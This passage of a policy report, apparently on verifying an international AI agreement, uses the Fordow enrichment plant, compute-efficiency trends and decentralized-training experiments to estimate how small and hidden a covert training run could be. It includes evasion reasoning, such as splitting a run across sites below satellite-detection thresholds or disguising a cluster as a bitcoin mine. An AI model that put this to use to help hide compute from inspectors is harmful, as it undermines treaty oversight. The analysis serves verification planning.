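The rule's weak point is the word "know", because a supplier that believes a false story about the final customer may not have knowingly broken it. The Megaspeed case suggests that sellers can believe such stories for a long time. The rule is less than a month old, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

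### Fordow and the argument from size

Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom, is the best-known case in which officials used a facility's size to challenge its stated purpose. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that splits easily. The same centrifuges can produce uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, which most power reactors need, or to about 90%, which weapons need.

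The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant on September 25, 2009. A few days earlier, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in a short letter that it was building a pilot plant for 5% enrichment. American officials believed that Iran wrote the letter because it had learned that the plant was no longer secret.

Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. In the American Presidency Project's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), the officials said this made no commercial sense but was "the right size" for a bomb or two a year. By their figures, about 4,000 working centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's declared plant, produced two kilograms of low-enriched uranium a day. At that rate, 3,000 would produce about 550 kilograms a year. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes a year, so Fordow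 would have needed more than 35 years to make one year's fuel. A bomb takes only 15 to 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. President Obama made the same argument publicly in the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow*, Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka agreed that Fordow was far too small for commercial fuel, but argued that it was also too small to be of much use to a weapons program. They calculated that Iran's centrifuges were running at only 20 to 25% of the expected performance. They thought Fordow might be one of several secret plants and the only one discovered.

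Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, replied that this argument rested mainly on the claim that 3,000 centrifuges would take about a year to make enough uranium for a weapon. The officials had estimated one or two bombs a year, so the two sides' figures were close. They disagreed more about whether a government would bother to build a secret plant for one bomb a year.

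Documents that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 largely supported the officials. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) found that Iran had designed the plant to turn low-enriched uranium into weapon-grade uranium, enough for at least one or two weapons a year. Starting from low-enriched uranium would roughly triple its output. The documents also contradicted Iran's account of when the work began. Iran had told the IAEA that it converted an existing military site in 2007, but construction may have started as early as 2002. A satellite image from June 2004 shows the tunnel entrances, more than five years before the public learned what they were for.

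### Why the argument works less well for computing

Fordow was too small for its civilian cover story, because a reactor uses tonnes of fuel and enriching that much commercially takes a plant many times larger. An AI cluster is hardly ever too small for its cover story, because ordinary computing has no such minimum size. Iran Watch puts the floor area needed for 3,000 centrifuges at about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square meters), and a data center of that size could belong to a bank, a university or a phone company.

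A computing facility's size makes its cover story implausible only when the facility is too large. OBON's servers would have needed a large share of Thailand's data center capacity, and a 100 MW bitcoin mine would stand out in Norway. An owner can avoid this problem by choosing a more common type of building or a smaller site. Iran, by contrast, could have made Fordow look commercial only by making it enormous.

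Centrifuges also have only one use, so inspectors who see a hall full of them know that someone is enriching uranium and can check the enrichment level. Inspectors learn much less from seeing a hall full of AI chips, and the operator can switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run without moving any equipment.

The officials said they had been looking for a second secret plant for years, because inspectors were already watching Natanz, and that they had information about Fordow's purpose from the beginning. Its size did not lead them to it, but they later used the argument from size to persuade other governments. They waited to do so because a tunnel at an early stage of construction "could have multiple uses". Treaty inspectors could face the same choice about whether to wait with a half-built data center, but waiting would be riskier. Centrifuges take months to install and more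 time to produce enough uranium for a bomb, whereas a cluster could finish a training run in 100 days.

An AI agreement could still copy one rule from the nuclear case. The IAEA held that Iran had to declare a new plant as soon as construction began, so other governments could show that Iran had broken the rules without proving that it wanted a bomb. A similar duty to declare AI data centers would let inspectors treat an undeclared one as a violation, whatever its chips were doing.

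### The cases nobody knows about

All these cases became public because the concealment failed or the owner stopped caring about it. They show how hiding a facility can go wrong, but not how often it works, because nobody can count the facilities that are still hidden. The 13,827 known illegal mines in Malaysia could be nearly all of those that ever existed there or a small fraction.

The known cases also make concealment look shorter than it is, because a site is counted only once someone finds it. Suppose a country has ten secret sites, and inspectors find five of them after a year and never find the others. The public record would show five sites, each hidden for one year.

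Epoch AI's list of chip diversions also excludes attempts known to have failed, so it is missing both the smugglers whom customs officers stopped and those whom nobody noticed. Governments may also know about sites that they haven't announced, as the United States did with Fordow for several years. Facilities therefore stay hidden from the public longer than from intelligence services, and an agreement would depend on how long they stay hidden from the latter.

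Totals that don't rely on finding individual sites can reduce the problem. A utility can compare the electricity it sends out with the electricity it bills for, and chip accounting does something similar with factory output. But a total only shows that something is missing, and finding the site can take years. Iranian documents seized in 2018 include a schedule for a pilot centrifuge plant, separate from Fordow, that was 4% complete in early 2002. Albright and colleagues, writing 17 years later, had the schedule but still did not know where the plant was, though Iran may never have finished it.

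## Measured trends in the compute a given capability needs

Training an AI model of a given ability takes less and less computing hardware, because chips do more arithmetic per watt and developers get more out of each operation. A building that is too small to be used to break an agreement this year may therefore be large enough next year, even if nobody adds a rack. The uranium needed for a bomb, by contrast, is about the same today as when Fordow became public.

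Gains from better algorithms and better hardware multiply, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) argued in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the operations needed to train a program to recognize pictures as well as AlexNet, a famous program from 2012. That number fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 times a year. Hardware improving at the traditional pace of Moore's law would have added a factor of 11 over the same period. Together, the two gains would have made the same ability about 480 times easier to reach in seven years.

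### Computing per watt

A common working figure for hardware efficiency is an improvement of 1.6 times a year. Whether it still holds depends on the numbers the chips work with. The H100 dates from 2022 and Rubin from 2026, and a Rubin draws about 2.5 times as much power from the grid:

| Numbers used for training | Gain per watt, H100 to Rubin | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both chips | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
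| 8-bit on both chips | 3.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 16-bit on the H100, 8-bit on Rubin | 7 times | 1.6 times |

So a developer gets the full 1.6 only by switching to shorter numbers over time. Many developers have done that, but they can't keep doing it forever, since Nvidia's newest training format already uses four-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's projection for Google's Omaha site gives nearly the same rate, close to 1.6 times a year. The site had about 840 H100e per megawatt of IT power in September 2026 and should have about 2,290 in late 2028. Costs fall more slowly. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year.

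A cheater can benefit from better hardware only by getting new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Any cluster they miss then keeps its old chips, so its hardware efficiency stops improving. Better algorithms are much harder to keep from a cheater, because a team can copy them from a paper.

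### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires knowing each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep the compute secret. New models also soon get nearly full marks on any given test, which makes it hard to compare models released several years apart.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate the trend from the limited data available. The simpler one is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. With only a handful of models per line, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

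The other way is to fit a statistical model of compute, time and ability to all the data at once. This uses more of the evidence but relies on assumptions, such as that every company has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has made his own estimate, argued that this assumption alone could make one published growth rate up to nine times too high.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, and Scher and Thiergart use this figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of 6 with its main method, which puts many different tests on one scale. A simpler method in the same paper, which the paper calls "quite unreliable", gives a median of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft, has guessed 20.

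| Estimate | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 times | 2–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10 times | 2–400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI's post, best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |

The ranges are very wide, and they aren't all the same kind of interval. Most of the estimates also miss much of what developers do after the first stage of training, where progress has recently been fast. But developers sometimes tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. A researcher who worked on several of these estimates writes in the Epoch AI post that their best guess of 10 might change from one day to the next.

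The compute needed to reach a given capability likely falls severalfold each year. An inspection plan that assumes a factor of exactly 3, or exactly 10, relies on a number that could easily be wrong.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

A new kind of evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

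In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. At the new rate, loss falls as much in seven months as it did in four years at the old rate. All three work with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

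Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it uses better methods, and a chart of loss against release dates can't separate the two. A seven times faster fall in loss therefore doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency is improving seven times faster. The LessWrong user gw makes this objection in *gw's Shortform* (2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then released a model around March 2026 that the company's president described as two years of research arriving together. If that's right, the faster fall is mostly delayed progress appearing at once, and the rate should drop again.

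Broad measures of ability also show no matching bend. METR suggested on December 5 that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better need not solve problems better by the same amount. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes the suggestion. METR offers it only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

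Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's main example. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137.

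The loss data are a reason to worry that compute requirements are falling faster than the older estimates suggest, so a covert cluster could be smaller than those estimates imply, but the data don't provide a better estimate of the rate.

### How fast a 100 MW run shrinks

The power needed to reach a fixed level of capability, if the length of the run stays the same, is:

power needed = starting power ÷ (algorithmic gain × hardware gain)^years

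If the two gains are annual factors of 3 and 1.6, the requirement falls by a factor of 4.8 each year, and a tenfold fall takes about a year and a half. If they are 6 and 1.6, a tenfold fall takes one year. The table starts from a site with 100 MW of grid power, which is enough for a 100-day run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s.

| Yearly gains | Time to fall tenfold | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
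|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3, chips 1.6 | 1.5 years | 21 MW | 4.3 MW | 0.9 MW |
| Algorithms 6, chips 1.6 | 1.0 years | 10 MW | 1.1 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Algorithms 10, chips 1.6 | 0.8 years | 6 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.02 MW |
| Algorithms 6, no new chips | 1.3 years | 17 MW | 2.8 MW | 0.5 MW |
| Algorithms 3, no new chips | 2.1 years | 33 MW | 11 MW | 3.7 MW |
| Algorithms 2, no new chips | 3.3 years | 50 MW | 25 MW | 13 MW |

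In the second row, the site's power falls to 10 MW, the threshold for satellite detection, after one year. After two years, the site is small enough to pass for one of several thousand ordinary data centers. Inspectors choosing data centers at random would then need about 2,000 visits for an even chance of finding it, up from about 70 for the original site.

Cutting off new chips delays the tenfold fall only modestly, by about three months if algorithms improve sixfold a year and about seven months if they improve threefold. The last row is the most favorable to inspectors, but it assumes a twofold gain, which is at the bottom of most of the published ranges.

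The owner of a hidden cluster can train more capable models without adding hardware by waiting for training methods to improve. A 10 MW cluster of H100s disguised as a bitcoin mine can do 6 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a year-long run on the same machines two years from now could train a model that would take more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods.

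A limit written in FLOP loosens in the same way. Under the same assumption, in two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows, would do what now takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring has to cover more and more computing over time, or a great deal from the start. They add that algorithmic progress is the more worrying of the two trends, because a team can use a better method in its next run and because AI may soon do much of the research.

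### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute the best models take, and a disclosure in December 2026 showed that their guesses had been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Faisal reports that Kaplan repeated this in a post the same day. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of the news, says that the total includes reinforcement learning and quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".

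An earlier hint came in March 2025, when Willison posted a note in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. But Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger, so most people assumed that the 2026 models were much bigger.

A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 50 to 60 MW on H100s with 16-bit numbers, but only 7 to 8 MW on Rubins with 8-bit numbers. The H100 cluster would draw about half as much power as the average bitcoin mine in the American count, and the Rubin cluster would be below the size at which data centers can be reliably recognized in satellite images. Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and hasn't said which numerical format it trained these models in, so its runs could be anywhere in this range.

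Training takes much less computing than the size of the giant AI campuses suggests. Amazon's New Carlisle site, with 818,000 H100e, could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days if all its chips did 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak. Spread over 100 days, the same run would use 1.8% of the site. That is not far above the 1% of computing that inspectors might miss at a declared data center.

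A cheater doesn't necessarily need a data center the size of a small city, because companies use those sites mainly for experiments and work for customers. For a model like most of the 2026 Claudes, the training run itself was always small enough to disguise. The argument behind Plan A, that AI chips are hard to hide because they sit in such large data centers, is therefore true of most chips but not necessarily of the ones a cheater would need.

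Plan A would publish new training methods, on the theory that inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. The LessWrong user backslashN argues that if frontier models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, unmonitored clusters may already be nearly large enough to train them. Another commenter adds that any pause in AI development would then have to be shorter, because secret projects would catch up sooner.

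In the same discussion, however, Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of AI models, points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that these are probably the strongest models. He suggests that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For the next big model, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, he expects around 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Training it on Rubins with 16-bit numbers would take a site of roughly 500 MW. These are one outsider's guesses, and after Anthropic's news he roughly halved his earlier compute estimates for models in the Opus 4 series.

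### Everything besides the final run

Companies use far more computing than it takes to train their finished models. They test ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong, generate training data and answer customers' questions. A state that could hide only the final training run might not know how to design it without those tests.

Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP should cost about $100 million, or roughly 0.25% of Anthropic's annual rate.

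Much of the rest of the compute goes to serving customers. There isn't a good public breakdown, but *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable. If Anthropic's share were similar, its research compute would be enough for about 260 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. Ten final training runs of that size would use only about 4% of that research compute.

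A covert project would surely need less than that, because it doesn't have to rediscover everything. If it uses ten times as much computing for experiments as for its final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and has two years for both, it needs 44,000 H100s and 75 to 88 MW, or about 2,500 Rubins using 8-bit numbers and 11 to 12 MW. Experiments would therefore turn an easily hidden project into one of moderate size.

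Experiments are also easier to spread out than a single run, because separate tests don't need to share a building. Under the proposals that ban or regulate only runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could do a lot of research openly and hide only the last step. The MIRI draft closes most of this gap by monitoring runs above 10²² FLOP.

Research computing also affects how quickly a secret team can improve its methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

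software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A secret team with as many researchers as a leading company but 1% of its research computing would progress at about 13% of the company's speed. If the company cuts the compute a given capability needs by a factor of 10 a year, the team on its own would cut it by a factor of only about 1.3. Without new chips, the team would take almost eight years to shrink its cluster tenfold.

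The exponents are rough and the formula describes companies, not governments, but it suggests that the fast rates in the table apply to a covert project only if methods leak or are public. Plan A's rule that developers must share their advances would help such a project a good deal in this respect. Supporters of the rule want it for other reasons and were counting on big clusters being easy to find.

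An agreement would probably also slow progress for everyone. In Dean and Larsen's example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing that goes to capability research from 66% to 20%. By Greenblatt's formula, if the number of researchers stayed the same, progress would continue at 58% of its previous speed, and a tenfold yearly gain would fall to slightly less than fourfold. All the measured rates come from an open race with fast-growing budgets, so they are probably too high for a world with a treaty in force.

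### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some new methods help large runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued up to 10²³ FLOP, it would need more than 20,000 times less.

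That extrapolation is very long, since none of the experiments went above 10¹⁸ FLOP. But it may explain how GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 could differ so much in efficiency when their designs don't look that different. The models came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10 times a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. A few changes that help more at larger scale could account for much of that gap. Forethought, a research institute, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that such changes probably explain most of the algorithmic gains in pretraining loss.

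These gains may overstate how much a covert project can shrink its training run, which could help inspectors. The companies that measured them were making their runs bigger every year, while a covert project wants a smaller one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and finds that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 3. If it compares the methods at the size of its 2025 run instead, the gain is 2.5. Davidson thinks the correction is small for companies that compare their methods every few months.

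Comparisons of a small recent model with a large old one already measure what small runs can do, so they are relevant to a cheater's small run. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 5 × 10²⁴ two years later, roughly what gpt-oss-120B took in 2025. The estimates are much less reliable for runs a hundred times smaller than that.

Better training data may explain the rest of the gains, and perhaps most of them. Epoch AI notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models. It is unclear whether a secret team could copy better data more easily than a new algorithm. A company can protect its data more easily than its ideas, which departing staff take with them, but anyone with a good model can use it to write more data.

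### Starting from a downloaded model

A covert project may not have to do most of the training itself. Several developers let anyone download their trained models, and the best of these are only months behind the best closed ones. Copies can't be recalled once they have been downloaded, so a state that downloads a model before signing an agreement keeps the benefit of all the compute the developer used to train it.

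One of the two ways to use the model is to train it further. Across GPT-4o, o1 and o3, large amounts of reinforcement learning raised the score from 127 to 149, while the pretraining loss hardly changed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, on hard science and mathematics questions, the early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, matched models trained with about ten times as much compute.

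Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute that later training takes today. If it were a tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, the covert part would be 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's cap on further training. Completing it in 100 days would take 5 to 6 MW with H100s, or less than 1 MW with Rubins using 8-bit numbers.

The state could also use the downloaded model to teach a new one, a method called distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% of the compute. Studies of algorithmic efficiency usually count only the small model's compute, which critics say exaggerates progress. That count is the right one for an inspector, because the teacher was trained somewhere else, perhaps legally and years ago, and only the student's training takes up space in the hidden building.

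Distillation reduces the compute needed to match a downloaded model, but it doesn't by itself produce a better one. A state that wants a model well beyond anything published still has to get the extra ability from its own training. A cover story is therefore much easier for a project trying to match published models than for one trying to surpass them.

### The compute behind dangerous capabilities

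These trends would be more useful if anyone knew how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Developers test their models for skills such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, but they rarely publish how much compute they used to train those models.

In a reply to backslashN, Nesov gives one of the few specific figures. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if methods found since then have tripled training efficiency, another developer would now need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Nesov uses this to argue against the more pessimistic reading of Anthropic's news, since models below 10²⁶ FLOP may not be the dangerous ones.

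With 16-bit numbers, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100 days on Rubins drawing 31 to 36 MW, which is above the detection line. Another year of threefold gains would cut the power needed to 10 to 12 MW, and a year of sixfold gains would cut it to 5 to 6 MW. A developer who trained for a whole year could already do the same run with 9 to 10 MW. If a model like Fable 5.0 is where the danger starts, then by Nesov's argument, inspectors have only about a year.

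If these trends continued for long enough, the required cluster would be too small to need a cover story. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² FLOP in about a week. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would reach that level in four years if algorithms improved 10 times a year, in about five years at 6 times and in more than eight years at 3 times. Epoch AI suggests that once the best models can help beginners make biological weapons, beginners may soon be able to train such models themselves. These projections extend the trend far beyond the evidence. There must be some minimum amount of training compute that can produce a given capability, but nobody knows what it is.

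Even a reliable figure for the compute used to train one model would give inspectors only an upper limit on what its capabilities require. The first developer to reach a capability usually uses more compute than later developers, who may be able to start from a downloaded model.

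## Experiments in training one model across separate sites

A training run too large for one inconspicuous building might fit into several smaller ones. If eight sites can train one model together, inspectors can't rule out a large covert run by checking every large building, and they learn little about the size of a project from the size of one site. Companies and volunteers have both trained models across separate sites, though they did it openly.

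### How several sites train one model

In ordinary training, chips process a batch of data, combine their results into one small change to the model, and start on the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating each other several times a second. This is easy over the short cables inside a building but can be impractically slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take 5,000 years to train this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second.

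Low-communication training makes the exchanges much rarer. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps.
3. The sites work out how far each copy has moved from the starting point.
4. They average these changes, apply the result to the shared model, and begin the next round from there.

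The basic update is:

new model = old model − step size × average of (old model − each site's copy)

With a step size of 1, this just averages the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which improves the model a good deal. The original experiments ran up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, so the sites sent about 500 times less data.

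Later versions send even less data between sites. Sites can send the model in pieces while the chips keep working, round off the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes and hold the rest for later rounds. Epoch AI estimates that one such version cuts the data sent about 100-fold overall, even with far fewer training steps between exchanges.

### The runs so far

INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was an early test of DiLoCo over the internet. Its groups of chips trained independently for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI rates the model about as good as a conventionally trained one from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. The run used at most 112 H100s, while Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model that year on 16,384.

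*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet on record. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and a blockchain system scored and paid the participants. The batch sizes and number of steps imply that, on average, no more than about 25 groups contributed at a time. Each group compressed its update by a factor of 146, from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

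Google DeepMind has tested a more robust version, Decoupled DiLoCo, in which no group of chips has to wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a run across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with ordinary training in detail.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Groups of chips | Data exchange | Result |
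|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 | Every 100 steps | Similar to a conventional model with the same compute |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 25 or fewer | 2 gigabytes per group every 30 steps | Close to older conventional models |
| Google DeepMind, four regions, 2026 | 12 billion | Not given | 4 | 2–5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than ordinary training on the same task |
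| Google DeepMind, quality test, 2026 | 5 billion | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 8 | 1/24 of the model at every step | 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% for ordinary training |

The compute figures use the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 scored 65.6% with almost twice the compute. This comparison makes Covenant-72B look better than it is, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and a conventional run with 2026 methods would probably beat Llama 2 using much less compute. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from another internet project, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give on a test with four choices per question. That result suggests that these projects can go badly wrong, though dividing a run doesn't by itself explain a score that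 low, since Covenant-72B was larger and did far better.

A conventional run launched the same year was to use more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the open project, whose first stage of training was due to finish on December 1. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives its size as 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months on 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which would draw only about 2 MW from the grid. A cheater who wanted a model of either size would not need to divide the run across sites.

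### How much efficiency does division cost?

Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the cost keeps growing at that rate, the compute needed to match a single cluster is:

extra compute factor = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

Training across 20 sites would need about 1.8 times the compute of training at one site, and training across 10,000 sites would need 6 times the compute of training at one. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

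Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss in performance with eight groups, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. The two findings may not conflict. A 1.5-fold difference in compute might change test scores by less than a point or two, which could be too small to distinguish from noise. Google's researchers also find that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, so a large covert run might lose less than the small experiments did. Inspectors would be sensible to assume that a cheater using eight sites needs between zero and 50% more compute.

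### Large companies and private fiber

Companies with enough money can avoid most of this loss by connecting their data centers with private optical fiber, which is fast enough to exchange updates after every batch. IFP, an American think tank, reported in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini Ultra on 55,000 of its own chips in several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* adds that Google split its training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a similar method in 2025 with two data centers 1,000 km apart.

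The same article analyzes a hypothetical 10,000 MW training run spread across 23 sites and connected by 4,800 km of fiber. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centers, and exchanging data would make the run at most 5% longer. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because a single campus is simpler to run and every extra link can fail.

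*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers. Customers can also rent a cluster that is split between sites. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one that joins two buildings 83 km apart. As such links become common, inspectors will have less reason to suspect heavy traffic between two data centers.

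### How far can it scale?

Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips this decade. The largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. They were still about 1,000 times smaller than the run that trained Grok 4. At those rates, they would need five and a half years from the end of 2025 to catch up.

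To estimate how long the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The bitcoin network's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site capable of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A dangerous model may need less compute than Grok 4 did. Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is only about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B, so internet runs would reach it in less than two years if they kept growing 20-fold a year.

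The shortage of volunteers would not hold back a government, which could use chips it already owned. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. A covert state project would control all its chips, as a company does, but might have to rely on ordinary internet connections.

### A 40 MW run at eight sites

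Suppose a covert run needs 40 MW of grid power, enough for 7 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days with H100s and 16-bit numbers. A single 40 MW site is well above 10 MW, the level at which data centers can be found reliably in satellite imagery. Eight sites of 5 MW each could supply the same power while staying below that level. If splitting the run raises the compute needed by half, either each site draws 7.5 MW or the run takes 150 days at 5 MW per site. Each site is still below 10 MW in both cases.

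Now suppose each site has a 10% chance of discovery, independent of the others. The chance that inspectors find at least one is:

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

The project is more likely than not to lose at least one site, even though each site is probably safe. Whether splitting the run helps the cheater depends on how easily inspectors would have found a single large site. Splitting helps if they had a 90% chance of finding it, but makes things slightly worse if they had a 50% chance. Even in the 90% case, splitting stops helping once the risk at each small site exceeds 25%.

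The 10% chance of finding each site is an assumption. The world has about 4,000 data centers between 1 and 10 MW, so inspectors choosing sites at random would need to visit about 400 of them to reach it. If the 10% is an annual risk and the sites are exposed only during a 100-day run, the chance of finding at least one falls to 21%, though construction and deliveries would raise it.

Dividing the run further brings diminishing returns. By the formula above, training across 40 sites would need about twice the compute of training at one, so each site would draw 2 MW rather than 1 MW. To keep the total risk at 57%, the cheater would have to reduce each site's risk to 2.1%.

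### When the sites are not independent

Real sites would have things in common, such as a supplier, a building design or a government department that pays the bills. This table keeps each site's own chance of direct discovery at 10%, but changes how the discoveries are related:

| Assumption | At least one site found | All eight found |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and no site leads to another | 57% | Almost 0% |
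| Each discovery has an even chance of exposing the rest | 57% | 34% |
| Any discovery exposes the rest | 57% | 57% |
| The search method has a 20% chance at every site or no chance at any, with equal odds | 42% | Almost 0% |
| All sites share one weakness, which inspectors find or miss | 10% | 10% |

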